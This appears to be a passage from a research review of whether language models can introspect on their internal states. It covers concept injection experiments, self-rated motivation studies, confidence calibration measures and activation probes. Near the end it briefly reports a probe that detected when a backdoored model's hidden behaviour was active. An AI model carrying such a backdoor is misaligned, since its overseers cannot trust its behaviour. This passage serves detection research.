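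Lindsey's experiments create an internal state on purpose, so that the researcher knows what a correct report would be. To make a vector for "bread", Lindsey gave a model the prompt "Tell me about bread" and recorded the residual stream at one layer, on the last token before the reply. Doing the same for other words and subtracting their average leaves what is specific to bread:

v = a(bread) − average of a(other words)

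Here a is the recorded activation vector. In a new conversation, Lindsey added v to the residual stream h at the same layer:

h′ = h + αv

α sets the strength of the injection, and values of 2 and 4 worked best. The prompt explained that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into the model's activations and would do so on some trials. The injection started just before the words "Trial 1" and continued throughout the reply. The model had to answer whether it detected an injected thought and, if so, what it was about. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported a thought before naming the concept, because a model that first wrote "bread", for example, could have inferred the injection from its own text.

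Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models in the study, succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best injection layer and strength. In the rest, they missed or misdescribed the injected state. None of the production models (the versions Anthropic offered to customers) claimed to detect an injection in 100 trials without one, so the successes are unlikely to be lucky guesses. Even in successful trials, the evidence supports only the detection and the name of the concept. One reply called the injected pattern "overly intense", which may be embellishment.

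Success depended heavily on the layer, peaking about two thirds of the way through Opus 4.1. Injections in later layers sometimes made the model mention the concept without reporting an injected thought. In another experiment, Lindsey put an unrelated word into the model's reply and asked whether it had meant to say it. The model usually said it had not, but was more likely to say the word was intended if Lindsey had injected the matching concept into its earlier activations. This injection had the strongest effect in a layer slightly past the halfway point. Detecting an injected thought and judging whether a word was intended therefore probably use different mechanisms, which is evidence against a single centre for introspection.

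Lindsey also tested more mundane explanations. The same vectors did not increase "yes" answers to unrelated questions whose normal answer was "no", which is evidence against a general bias toward "yes". The model still detected 18% of injections when the prompt allowed it to discuss any concept after answering "no", which suggests that claiming a detection was not just a way to bring up the injected concept, such as bread. The explanation in the prompt seems to matter, though. When the prompt asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 replies suggested introspection.

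### Replications and objections

In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the experiment with 821 concepts on two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. At the best layer, Qwen reported an injection in 54% of its coherent replies and Llama in 32%. Neither model reported an injection in trials without one, but they named the right concept at most 14% of the time at any layer. When Qwen named a wrong concept, it was "apple" about three quarters of the time. The models apparently detected that something was unusual and then often filled in a common, concrete word. A "40%" could likewise be a typical percentage that a model produces when a question calls for one.

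Lederman and Mahowald's controls also found more bias than Lindsey's. At one setting, the injected Qwen claimed 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands. When asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow, it answered "yes" in 16% of coherent replies. It reported injected thoughts more often than it made either of these claims at that layer, so they still regard the effect as real there. At many other layers, it was as likely to claim that someone had injected thoughts into a different model as into itself. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) found that a general shift towards "yes" explained the whole effect in the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B.

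*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traces how Google's Gemma 3 27B detects injections. Certain "gate" features normally push the model towards answering "no". An injection activates many other features, which suppress the gates. When the researchers reset the gates to their normal values, the detection rate fell from 39.5% to 10.1%, so the reports depend on identifiable internal activity. The mechanism develops during post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Before post-training, the model reported an injection in about 40% of trials whether or not there was one.

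A model's denial can also be a product of training. When the researchers removed a direction involved in refusing requests, Gemma's detection rate rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) found that a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters almost always denied an earlier injection, although its middle layers contained clear signs of it. After the model read a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, its sensitivity rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, with only 0.6% more false alarms. A chatbot's denial that it has any motivation is therefore little better evidence than a claim that its motivation is at 40%.

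Singh and colleagues question what the successful models detect. They added trials in which nobody changed the activations, but the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B often classified these as injections too. Even when the models had a separate option for manipulation through the prompt, they couldn't reliably distinguish it from injection. Their reports are therefore consistent with a general sensitivity to anything unusual. This objection is convincing for the models tested, but Singh and colleagues could not run the test on the Claude models in the original study.

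*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) reports the most thorough negative result, from tests of eight open models with up to 15 billion parameters. Ferrara altered an attention head, a learned feature or a point in the residual stream, then asked each model whether its computation had changed. In matched sham trials, Ferrara asked the same questions without altering anything. The models had a 0.5007 chance of scoring a trial with a change higher than a sham trial, counting ties as half, where guessing would give 0.5. Yet a simple probe detected the changes from the same activations with 75% accuracy in one model and 95.8% in another. A model that Ferrara finetuned for the task reported the changes almost perfectly.

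A model can contain information about its own state without using it in its answer. One Qwen model always gave the same yes-or-no answer, but it reported lower confidence in that answer when Ferrara had changed something. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (November 2026) describes a similar gap for an injected "pain state". The state changed a model's behaviour and could still be detected in the activations that produced the answer. The model could be trained to name the state without error, but without that training its reports hardly exceeded those in matched controls.

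These findings may not conflict with Lindsey's, because the models were mostly smaller, the changes were different and the questions were less suggestive. Other work supports a causal link under favourable conditions. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) varied the position of the injection in a text and identified components that affect whether a model reports an injection and which position it names. On balance, some models can report some planted changes, but too unreliably for an unchecked self-report to count as a measurement.

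### Learning to report a chosen direction

A report of "40% motivation" would describe a model's ordinary processing, whereas an injection is a crude disturbance. Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can learn to report ordinary activity in *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*. They borrowed the idea from neurofeedback, in which people see a live score computed from their own brain activity and try to change that score.

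Ji-An and colleagues showed language models sentences about moral and immoral actions. They averaged each sentence's activations over its tokens, measured the result along one direction in activation space, and labeled the sentence according to whether the value was high or low. The prompt listed up to several hundred labeled sentences, and the model had to predict the label of a new one. The researchers didn't tell it what the direction meant. Llama 3.1 8B did best when the direction separated moral from immoral sentences. It did moderately well on directions along which activations vary a lot, and worse on those along which they vary little. The models could also shift their activations along some directions by writing suitable sentences. The researchers conclude that the directions a model can report make up a "metacognitive space" with far fewer dimensions than its whole activation space.

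Singh and colleagues doubt that the models read their own activations at all. A simple classifier given only the initial embeddings of a sentence's tokens predicted the labels at least as well as the model did. In another test, they shuffled the moral labels before finding a direction, so that the direction was unrelated to morality. The model's accuracy fell almost to the level of always guessing the more common label. Models may therefore have learned to recognise a type of sentence. If so, even the small reportable space overestimates what they can read from their own activations.

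### How a model adds 36 and 59

Arithmetic shows a clear mismatch between a model's explanation and its computation, because researchers can trace the computation and compare the two. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) approximated the MLPs of Claude 3.5 Haiku with a network of about 30 million more interpretable features. They traced how these features affected one another, then checked the result by suppressing features in the original model. The method gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

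When Haiku added 36 and 59, many mechanisms contributed to the correct answer, including one for sums near 92. Ji-An and colleagues recount that the model's explanation left out this mechanism and gave intermediate steps the model had not used. Textbooks and websites contain many explanations of addition, so a model can produce a plausible one without access to its own method. Haiku did correctly report its steps for another calculation, in which it took the square root of 0.64, multiplied by 5 and rounded down, but the addition example shows that an accurate explanation of one calculation does not guarantee an accurate explanation of another, even within arithmetic.

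### The Jacobian lens and reportable activity

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published by Anthropic researchers in 2026, partly explains why a model can report some of its internal states and not others. The researchers applied the J-lens (short for Jacobian lens), which Shone and Dunlap used to read single neurons, to the whole residual stream. Apart from a rescaling step, the residual stream h replaces the neuron's output in the earlier formula, so U J h gives one score for each token in the vocabulary. The researchers averaged J over 1,000 texts and included effects on later positions as well as the current one. The highest scores therefore belong to words that the activity would, on average, make the model more likely to produce now or later. Averaging picks out activity that the model could put into words in many contexts, rather than activity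 that leads to a word in one particular sentence.

Each token has its own direction in the residual stream. The researchers define the "J-space" as every vector they can build by adding positive amounts of a few of these directions, usually no more than 25. The J-space accounts for less than 10% of the variance in activations at any layer. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, describes this as less than a tenth of the model's internal activity. Unlike the composite's 40%, the variance figure has a defined total and a procedure for computing the share.

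In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to think of a sport and then name it. "Soccer" scored highly on the J-lens just before the answer. When the researchers replaced the "soccer" direction with an equal amount of "rugby", the model answered "rugby". They also injected single J-lens directions while the model was reading a question about injected thoughts, and the model named the right concept in most trials. The success rate was higher than in Lindsey's study, which used older models, but the vectors were also different, so the result does not establish that newer models are better at introspection.

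The researchers then took ordinary concept vectors, made in the same way as the "bread" vector, and split each into a part inside the J-space and a remainder. The J-space part accounted for only 6 to 7% of the variance. They swapped one concept for another using each part separately, at equal strength. Swapping the J-space part moved the new concept into the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainder. When the researchers prevented the remainder from affecting the J-space in later layers, the remainder's effect disappeared. So a small part of the activity representing a concept controls whether the model can report it.

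Much of a model's competence doesn't seem to depend on the J-space. When researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space while a model read a Spanish passage, the model named the language as French but continued the passage in fluent Spanish. If some process made a model more persistent without entering the J-space, the model might be unable to report it.

The name "global workspace" comes from a theory of consciousness in which specialised processes in the brain share selected information through a common system. Dehaene and Naccache, neuroscientists who helped to develop that theory, examine the comparison in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026). They call the finding a landmark and see many parallels, including limited capacity and the flexible use of shared information. However, they note that the brain's workspace should have its own neurons, whereas the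 J-space consists of directions in the same units that carry everything else, which makes it a poor candidate for an anatomical "centre". They also asked whether the J-space encodes confidence and errors. Anthropic's researchers have since found words such as "damn" there after a model was told to suppress a thought and failed. This suggests that the J-space registers errors to some extent, which is much less than a numerical estimate of confidence.

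The J-lens could reveal "motivation" or "40" in a model's activations before it answers a question about its processing. That would help explain where the answer came from, but it wouldn't show that the answer is correct.

### Testing a self-reported "40% motivation"

A model can report "bread" only if it has activity related to bread and that activity can lead it to output the word. Reporting what share of its processing is related to bread would also require access to the total, but no layer has access to what later layers have yet to compute. None of the experiments above tested whether models can measure such shares, and success at naming concepts is no evidence that they can.

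The closest existing test concerns ratings. Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Don't Ask*, had eight models with 1 to 27 billion parameters each hold 100 conversations. After each reply, they asked the model to rate its happiness, interest, focus or impulsivity from 0 to 9. They used the probabilities of the ten digits, rescaled to add up to one, to compute an average:

rating = 0 × P(0) + 1 × P(1) + … + 9 × P(9)

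Each rating is the average of the possible answers, weighted by their probabilities. If "6" has a probability of 0.5, "7" has 0.3 and "8" has 0.2, the rating is 6.7. The researchers compared these ratings with probes for the same four states. They had checked the probes by steering and by instructing the models to express each state.

Probe readings taken before the question explained only 2% of the variance in the ratings on average, even in the cases with a significant positive relationship. Readings taken after the question explained 13.6%. Asking the question changed the readings a lot, but a question about the length of the previous reply changed them just as much. Steering along a probe's direction changed the rating as expected in 25 of 32 combinations of model and state, so the ratings do depend on internal activity. But the rating was most closely related to the probe for its own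 state in only 9 of the 32. Larger models did no better on either measure. These results are a good reason to distrust a percentage that a model gives on request, though the study used only one wording per state and other wordings might work better.

To test a claim of "40% motivation", researchers would first have to choose a quantity to measure. For example, they could label certain components as motivational in advance and calculate those components' share of the squared norm during a task. This might be a poor definition of motivation, but it would provide a number to compare with the model's answer. They should measure it before asking the question, since the question can change the activations.

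Researchers should reword the question rather than repeat the same prompt, because repeated answers would differ only through random sampling. A model that answers 40% when asked what share goes to motivation should answer about 60% when asked what share does not. If researchers ask separately about motivation, confidence and innovation, defined as categories that don't overlap, the shares should total no more than 100%. They could also ask the model about a different model. If it answers 40% again, the figure probably reflects how such questions are usually answered.

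Consistent answers could still be wrong, so the researchers would also need tasks on which the chosen components' measured share varies widely, say from 10% to 60%. The model's answers should rise and fall with that share, and should predict it better than guesses by a second model that sees only the visible text. Finally, the researchers could directly reduce the components' contribution and check whether the reported percentage falls further than it does after sham trials, or after random changes that disrupt the output equally.

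## What behaviour and output probabilities show

A model's statement that it is motivated or confident is more informative if it predicts the model's later behaviour. Researchers can test this without looking inside the network by comparing the model's statements with its choices and performance. These tests can establish whether "motivation" and "confidence" refer to anything consistent enough to be worth looking for inside the network, but they can't measure what share of the model's processing is involved.

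### Ratings of motivation

The most extensive behavioural evidence on motivation comes from a study that Nahum and colleagues published in March 2026. They tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o Mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. All five are now old, and newer models may behave differently. The researchers wrote 1,305 short tasks, which ranged from explaining code to counting from one to a billion. Some tasks needed a body, and some were unethical or illegal, so the models ought to have refused them.

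Before each task, the researchers asked the model to rate its motivation to do it from 1 to 100. Programming tasks tended to get high ratings and repetitive tasks low ones. Task category explained 68% of the variance in ratings. One model's stated reason for its high rating of planning a holiday was that the task was "fun and creative".

Each model rated every task twice, and the two sets of ratings had an average correlation of 0.882, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship and 0 is none. Most of the difference between a model's two answers to the same prompt comes from random sampling, so the high correlation mainly means that the model doesn't spread its probability over very different ratings. The same correlation would be good evidence of a stable attitude in a person, because a person's mood and attention change between tests.

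Changing the question is a better test of stability. In one version, the researchers asked for ratings of interest, challenge, mastery, fear and value before asking about motivation overall. The overall rating still correlated at 0.84 with the original. For ratings the models gave after doing the task, the correlation was 0.64.

To compare the ratings with performance, the researchers had GPT-4o score each answer from 1 to 7 on seven criteria, including completeness and apparent effort. The average score correlated with the motivation ratings at 0.33 to 0.41, depending on when and how the researchers asked for the ratings. Squaring these correlations shows that the ratings explain only 11 to 17% of the variance in the scores, although Nahum and colleagues point out that studies of people find similar correlations. The highest correlation comes from a rating the model gave when it could see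 its own answer, so that rating may partly reflect its assessment of that answer.

The ratings also predicted choices. In separate sessions, the researchers showed each model 1,500 pairs of tasks and told it to choose one from each pair and do it. When a model chose the same task on both attempts, it had rated that task about 12 points higher than the other on average. According to the fitted equations, a ten-point higher rating roughly tripled the odds that GPT-4o would choose a task, but raised them by only about a fifth for Llama 3.1 8B.

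The models never did the tasks they chose, because the researchers stopped the output once a model stated its choice. They tested performance separately and limited answers to 1,000 tokens. The study therefore provides evidence about preferences between tasks and the quality of short answers, but little about persistence, which is also part of the definition of motivation.

### Promises, threats and discouragement

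Nahum and colleagues also tried to change the models' motivation by putting a sentence, or prefix, before the task. Eight prefixes were meant to motivate, for example by promising a $1,000 reward, and two were meant to discourage. In some choice trials, the researchers attached a prefix to one of the two tasks at random. The table gives averages across the five models for six of the prefixes.

| Prefix | Motivation rating (1–100) | Judged performance (1–7) | How often models chose the task with the prefix |
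|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.2 | 5.41 | 50% (by chance) |
| Competition | 84.2 | 5.39 | Not tested |
| Reward of $1,000 | 82.4 | 5.22 | 81% |
| Loss of money | 91.3 | 5.18 | Not tested |
| Punishment | 87.4 | 4.87 | 62% |
| Futility ("no point in trying hard") | 68.1 | 5.16 | 12.5% |
| Meaninglessness | 55.5 | 5.00 | Not tested |

All eight motivating prefixes raised the average rating, but none raised average performance. Threatening a model with punishment led to worse answers than telling it that the task was meaningless. Averages can hide differences between models, as the researchers warn, but only one of the 40 combinations of a model and a motivating prefix significantly improved overall performance. In that case, competition raised Gemini 2.0 Flash's score from 5.46 to 5.53. A few combinations raised the score for effort. The threat of losing money made answers about 5% longer on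 average, but no better.

Ratings and choices sometimes moved in opposite directions. A prefix stating that there was no point in trying raised GPT-4o's average rating from 81.6 to 85.8, yet GPT-4o chose the task with that prefix in only 25% of pairs. Promising money barely changed Llama's ratings, but Llama chose the rewarded task 88% of the time. These results are hard to explain if a single quantity underlies both ratings and choices, unless seeing two tasks side by side changes the effect of the prefix.

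### Other explanations for the motivation results

A model could produce much of this pattern from what it has read about people. Nahum and colleagues asked 162 people to rate 60 of the tasks, some for how motivated a typical person would be and others for how motivated an AI system would be. The models' own ratings correlated at 0.47 with the ratings for a person and at 0.39 with those for an AI system, although the two sets of human ratings did not correlate significantly with each other. People expected a person to be motivated to volunteer at an animal shelter and an AI system not to be, but the models gave this task high ratings, although a language model can't do it. Those ratings seem to reflect knowledge of what people enjoy more than a prediction of the models' own behaviour. The researchers suggest that models learn about human motivation mainly from text about people.

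The choice of tasks could also produce a correlation with performance. The list included 169 physical tasks, 70 that a model should refuse and 83 repetitive or exhausting ones, with some overlap. A model may give such tasks low ratings and then get low scores because it refuses, can't act in the physical world or reaches the 1,000-token limit. Mixing these tasks with ordinary ones would create a positive correlation even if the ratings did not predict performance on the ordinary ones. Calculating the correlation for ordinary tasks alone would test this explanation.

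GPT-4o judged every answer, including its own, and may have given higher scores to an enthusiastic style. Its scores for effort and quality had a correlation of 0.81, so it hardly measured effort separately from quality. Answer length, which doesn't depend on a judge, correlated more weakly with the motivation ratings, at 0.18 to 0.30.

A prefix may affect performance for reasons unrelated to motivation. Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) found in *Prompting Science Report 1* that being polite to a model sometimes improves its performance and sometimes lowers it. The futility prefix in the motivation study also gives the model information about its chance of success, because it includes a statement that the task is probably too difficult for the model. Confidence and motivation also overlap in the ratings. The mastery question was about how confident the model was that it could complete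 the task, and the answers had a correlation of 0.78 with motivation.

The design rules out some simpler explanations. The models rated and chose tasks in separate sessions, so they couldn't have picked a task just to be consistent with an earlier rating. A promised reward raised the rate of choosing a task from 50% to 81%, and because the researchers assigned the prefixes at random, the increase came from the wording rather than from differences between the tasks. But general knowledge about which tasks are enjoyable could influence both ratings and choices, even in separate sessions, and a prefix could change choices without changing anything that resembles motivation.

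On balance, the ratings are fairly stable and predict choices well in some models, but they predict performance weakly. Nahum and colleagues say they don't claim that motivation exists as an internal state, but their discussion calls motivation "an underlying mechanism", which goes further than their evidence.

### Calibration and discrimination

Confidence is easier to test than motivation because questions have right answers. *CALIBER* (2026) defines a model's confidence as calibrated if answers with confidence p are correct with probability p. For example, 80% of the answers to which a model assigns 80% confidence should be right. A confidence percentage therefore has a clear meaning, which the composite's motivation percentage lacks.

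The usual measure of miscalibration is expected calibration error, or ECE. Researchers sort the answers into bins by confidence and compute

ECE = sum over bins of (answers in bin / all answers) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

A perfectly calibrated model has an ECE of 0, but its confidence should also be higher for right answers than for wrong ones, which is called discrimination. The usual measure of discrimination is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. The Brier score combines calibration and discrimination. It is the average of (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better.

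Suppose that three models each answer ten questions and get six right:

| Model | Confidence it gives | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% for every answer | 0 | 0.5 | 0.24 |
| B | 90% for the six right answers, 80% for the four wrong ones | 0.38 | 1 | 0.26 |
| C | 80% for five answers, of which four are right, and 40% for the other five, of which two are right | 0 | 0.71 | 0.20 |

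Model A is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence does not help a user decide which answers to check. Model B is badly overconfident about its mistakes, but a user who knew what confidence it gives to right and wrong answers could identify every mistake. Model C has the best Brier score. Its AUROC comes from comparing each of its six right answers with each of its four wrong ones. The right answer has the higher confidence in 12 of these 24 pairs and the same confidence in 10. Each tie counts as half, so the AUROC is (12 + 5)/24, or about 0.71.

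Real results can resemble A or B. *Truth in Contrast* (2026) considers ECE together with the other two measures because predictions that barely separate right from wrong answers can still have a low ECE. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) finds models that separate them well but have a high ECE. Calibration also does not always improve with ability. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested the stated confidence of 15 frontier models on 200 questions. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and newer models were not always better calibrated than older ones.

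Researchers can often improve calibration without changing the model, by dividing its logits by a constant called a temperature before converting them to probabilities. In the earlier example, "Canberra" had a logit of 5 and "Sydney" had 3, which gave "Canberra" a probability of 0.88. With a temperature of 4, the probability is

e^(5/4) / (e^(5/4) + e^(3/4)) ≈ 0.62

Researchers choose the temperature on one set of questions and use it on another. With only two possible answers, this leaves the AUROC unchanged because every answer keeps its place in the ranking. Good calibration may therefore result largely from this later adjustment, so we can't infer from it what the model computed.

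### The logit difference and the folded X

A model might have a high logit for answer A because the evidence favours A, or partly because it tends to pick the letter A whatever the question. In July 2026, Kumaran and colleagues tested which description fits better. They used statistical decision confidence, the theory behind the rat experiments, and applied it to the logit difference:

LD = logit of A − logit of B

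The sign of LD gives the model's answer. Its size, |LD|, is how strongly the model favours that answer.

In the theory, evidence of strength Δ reaches the decision-maker with some random noise ε added, so that the decision depends on

d = Δ + ε

A positive d leads to one answer and a negative d to the other. The further d is from zero, the more likely the answer is to be right. Nobody can observe d directly, and the researchers asked whether LD behaves as d should. A deterministic model has no noise of this kind, so they made many images that were equally difficult but differed in irrelevant details, such as the exact position of a shape. If LD is a readout of d, it should meet four predictions:

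1. The stronger the evidence for A, the more often the model chooses A.
2. LD rises with the evidence for A.
3. Among equally difficult images, answers with a larger |LD| are more often right.
4. As the evidence gets stronger, |LD| rises for right answers and falls for wrong ones.

The last pattern, known as the folded X after the shape of its graph, is the strictest of the four. Stronger evidence should make a model less confident in its mistakes, because a mistake then requires enough noise to overcome that evidence, and when this happens, d usually ends up only just on the wrong side of zero. For example, suppose the noise is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. When Δ is 0.5, the average size of d is about 1.01 for right answers and 0.64 for wrong ones. When Δ is 2, the averages are about 2.06 and 0.37.

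The researchers gave multimodal models, which accept images as well as text, three simple visual tasks. The models had to identify which of two patches of noise had more contrast, which of two circles was larger, and whether a shape was more angular or more round. Qwen 2.5 7B met all four predictions on all three tasks. On the contrast task, |LD| rose by 8.08 per unit of evidence for right answers and fell by 1.11 for wrong ones. Image difficulty alone predicted whether the answer was right with an AUROC of 0.864, and adding |LD| raised this to 0.926. So LD carries information about the particular answer as well as the difficulty of the image. Similarly, rats' neurons fired differently after right and wrong choices of equal difficulty.

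Gemma 4 12B showed the folded X on two tasks. Kumaran and colleagues left out its results for circle size because it did little better than chance. Gemini Flash 3, a reasoning model, showed the folded X on the one task they gave it. Gemma 3 12B showed it on two of the three tasks. On the contrast task, its |LD| stayed flat for wrong answers instead of falling. The researchers treat this as neutral evidence because |LD| didn't rise either, but that is a little generous to the theory, which predicted a fall.

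The pattern also appeared when Qwen had to recall facts. Qwen answered 50,000 questions about which of two cities had the larger population. It was right only 61.8% of the time, yet |LD| rose with the difference in population for right answers and fell for wrong ones. Although |LD| followed the pattern the theory predicts, it was a poor guide to which answers to trust, with an AUROC of only 0.59 for telling right answers from wrong ones.

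Results were less clear with more complex images. In CLEVR, a set of computer-generated scenes of simple objects, the models had to say whether a certain object was present or whether two groups had the same number of objects. The researchers blurred the scenes to make the questions harder. |LD| still helped predict correctness after accounting for blur, but the folded X disappeared. For wrong answers, |LD| stayed about level in three of the four analyses and rose slightly in the fourth.

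Kumaran and colleagues don't count this as a failure of the theory. Blurring removes information without favouring either answer, so there is no known Δ from which to derive the folded X. This is reasonable, but it limits how far the theory can be tested. Most things people ask a chatbot are more like CLEVR than like judging the contrast of two patches, and few have a measurable amount of evidence for each possible answer.

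The researchers also checked whether Qwen acted on the signal. After it answered a contrast question, they showed it the image and its answer again. It could then give the answer to a user or abstain, and they instructed it to abstain if it didn't think the answer had a 60% chance of being right. Qwen abstained 87.7% of the time. The answers it gave to the user were right 99.95% of the time, compared with 92.2% for all its answers. Its decisions matched a simple rule of abstaining when |LD| was lowest on 91.6% of trials.

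Kumaran and colleagues call this near-optimal, and Qwen did select very well given how few answers it kept. But the answers it withheld were right 91.2% of the time, far above the 60% threshold in the instruction. In the terms of the earlier table, its decisions reflected good discrimination, because it ranked its answers well, but poor calibration, because it applied the threshold badly.

### Verbal confidence and the decision to commit

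Verbal confidence is what a chatbot states in words or numbers when people ask how sure it is, as opposed to a logit difference. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, asked whether it estimates the chance of being right. Each model answered a question and then, in a separate call, rated its confidence on a ten-step scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain". It was told only afterwards that it could commit to its answer or abstain. Four models without step-by-step reasoning were tested, and they also gave a confidence figure from 0 to 100.

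Kumaran compared verbal confidence with calibrated confidence, which comes from the probabilities of the answer options after a temperature adjustment. The temperatures were between 3.4 and 7.8, so the original probabilities had been far too extreme. For both kinds of confidence, he calculated one AUROC for predicting whether the answer was right and another for predicting whether the model would abstain. The results on multiple-choice questions from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, were:

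| Model | Verbal confidence: correctness | Verbal confidence: abstention | Calibrated confidence: correctness | Calibrated confidence: abstention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.56 | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.77 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.52 | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| GPT-4o | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.84 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.67 |

Verbal confidence was only slightly better than guessing at separating right answers from wrong ones, but it predicted abstention much better. Calibrated confidence predicted correctness and abstention about equally well for Gemma 4 and Qwen, but it predicted abstention better for Gemma 3 and GPT-4o. On a second, harder set of questions, calibrated confidence predicted both about equally well in all four models.

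The difference between the two figures could be misleading. Suppose that a model commits whenever its verbal confidence is at least 70%. Verbal confidence would then predict the decision perfectly, even if it were nothing more than a poor estimate of being right. Kumaran recognises this problem and tries to solve it by removing the part of verbal confidence that calibrated confidence can predict:

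remainder = verbal confidence − (a + b × calibrated confidence)

Here a and b are the values that give the best straight-line prediction. If verbal confidence were just a noisy estimate of being right, the remainder should be mostly noise, but it predicted abstention with a median AUROC of 0.64. Its median AUROC for correctness was 0.49. This argument assumes that calibrated confidence captures most of the model's evidence about its answer, which is plausible because calibrated confidence was the best predictor of correctness in these models. The effect was weaker for GPT-4o on SimpleQA, where the remainder predicted abstention with an AUROC of only 0.54.

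The original prompt told the models to be very careful and warned that some questions had no correct option. Without this warning, GPT-4o abstained on 35% of the SimpleQA questions instead of 72%, but verbal confidence still predicted abstention better than it predicted correctness in nearly every case. The pattern also held in 15 of 16 combinations of a reasoning model and a set of questions. The check on the remainder is weaker for reasoning models, because their uncertainty is spread over a long chain of reasoning and the probabilities at the end capture only some of it. Verbal confidence predicted correctness better than these probabilities did in four of the seven cases where Kumaran could compare them.

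"Confidence" therefore refers to at least two measurable things in language models. One is an estimate of how likely an answer is to be right. In models that answer without reasoning, calibrated confidence measures this better than verbal confidence does. The other is how ready the model is to stand by its answer, which verbal confidence reflects more than it reflects accuracy. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) likewise finds that verbal and calibrated confidence each help predict abstention when the analysis already includes the other. Anyone claiming that training "reinforces confidence pathways" would have to specify which of the two they mean, since training could make a model more willing to commit to an answer without making it better at recognising its mistakes.

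### From behaviour to mechanism

Different computations could produce even the best of these behavioural results. Kumaran and colleagues note that |LD| could be a probability of being right or just the raw strength of the evidence. Both would put the answers in the same order, so both would produce the folded X. An experiment could distinguish them by making the evidence less reliable without changing its strength. Answers with the same |LD| should be right equally often in both conditions if |LD| reflects reliability, and less often with the less reliable evidence if it doesn't. The visual tasks changed strength and reliability together, so they couldn't distinguish the two interpretations.

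The problem is worse for motivation. One program might store a single number for its motivation and use it both to rate tasks and to choose between them. Another might have no such number, and instead rate tasks by how much people seem to enjoy them and choose whichever resembles more of the requests it has seen. If people enjoy the kinds of task they often ask for help with, both programs will tend to choose the tasks they rate highly, even though only the first has anything we could call a motivation signal. Nahum and colleagues also find that models' answers about interest, challenge and value vary together, as do those about mastery and fear. They call these groups "want" and "able", but the grouping describes the answers and doesn't imply that a network has two corresponding parts.

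We need data from inside the network to tell whether a signal exists and where it is. In Gemma 4 31B, Kumaran recorded activations just after the model's answer, before it saw the prompt about abstaining. A probe trained on these activations predicted whether the model would later abstain with an AUROC of 0.94, compared with about 0.82 for all three confidence measures combined. A similar probe for correctness reached only about 0.66. The activations therefore contained information about the coming decision that the model's stated confidence and answer probabilities lacked.

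## Reading states from activations and the errors this invites

Probes like the one that predicted Gemma's abstentions learn from labelled examples. Suppose we want a probe that predicts whether a language model will answer a question correctly. We give the model a few thousand questions, record its activations h at one layer and token position, and label each question 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. The simplest kind, a linear probe, computes

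score = w·h + b

Here w is a list of weights as long as h, and b is a single number. The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. Training adjusts w and b until right answers tend to get high scores and wrong answers low ones. A standard function then converts the score to a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))

If h is (3, 2), w is (2, −1) and b is −1, the score is 6 − 2 − 1 = 3 and the probability is about 0.95. The list w is also a direction in activation space, and researchers who refer to a "confidence direction" often mean w.

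The probe then has to predict the labels of questions it was not trained on. A real activation vector has thousands of entries, and a probe with 4,096 weights can nearly always fit the labels of 1,000 training questions perfectly, even if someone assigned them by tossing a coin. New answers to the training questions do not make an adequate test set, since the probe can identify a repeated question from its activations.

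*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, recommends a further check called a control task. Researchers train the same kind of probe on random labels and subtract its accuracy from the real probe's. If the real probe is 85% accurate and the control 60%, the difference, called selectivity, is 25 percentage points. Low selectivity suggests that the probe is flexible enough to learn almost any set of labels.

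A probe that passes these checks still shows only that the information is available. Barez and colleagues point out that the information could be left over from earlier processing and never used, or that the probe might rely on something that tends to accompany the label. In one set of confidence experiments, probes worked at positions where steering had no effect. A failed probe is also only weak evidence that the information is absent, because it could be there in a form that a weighted sum can't extract.

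For some purposes, it doesn't matter whether the model uses the information. In a 2024 experiment described in the survey, researchers took the difference between a backdoored model's activations when it answered "yes" and "no" to whether it was doing something dangerous. This single direction detected when the backdoor was active with an AUROC above 0.99. Such an alarm can be useful even if nobody knows how the backdoor works.

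### Predicting whether an answer is right

*LLM Microscope* (Liu, Jain and colleagues, 2025) tested whether activations can predict correctness in six models with 3 to 13 billion parameters. The researchers used a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, to classify activations for the first token of each answer. Because a random forest isn't a linear probe, its success doesn't show that a single direction in the activations represents correctness.

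They summarise the accuracy as about 75%. To interpret that figure, we need to compare it with the accuracy of a classifier that ignores the activations and always gives the more common result. The table shows this baseline for TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. It also shows how well the models' stated confidence predicted correctness when the researchers asked for it after the answer.

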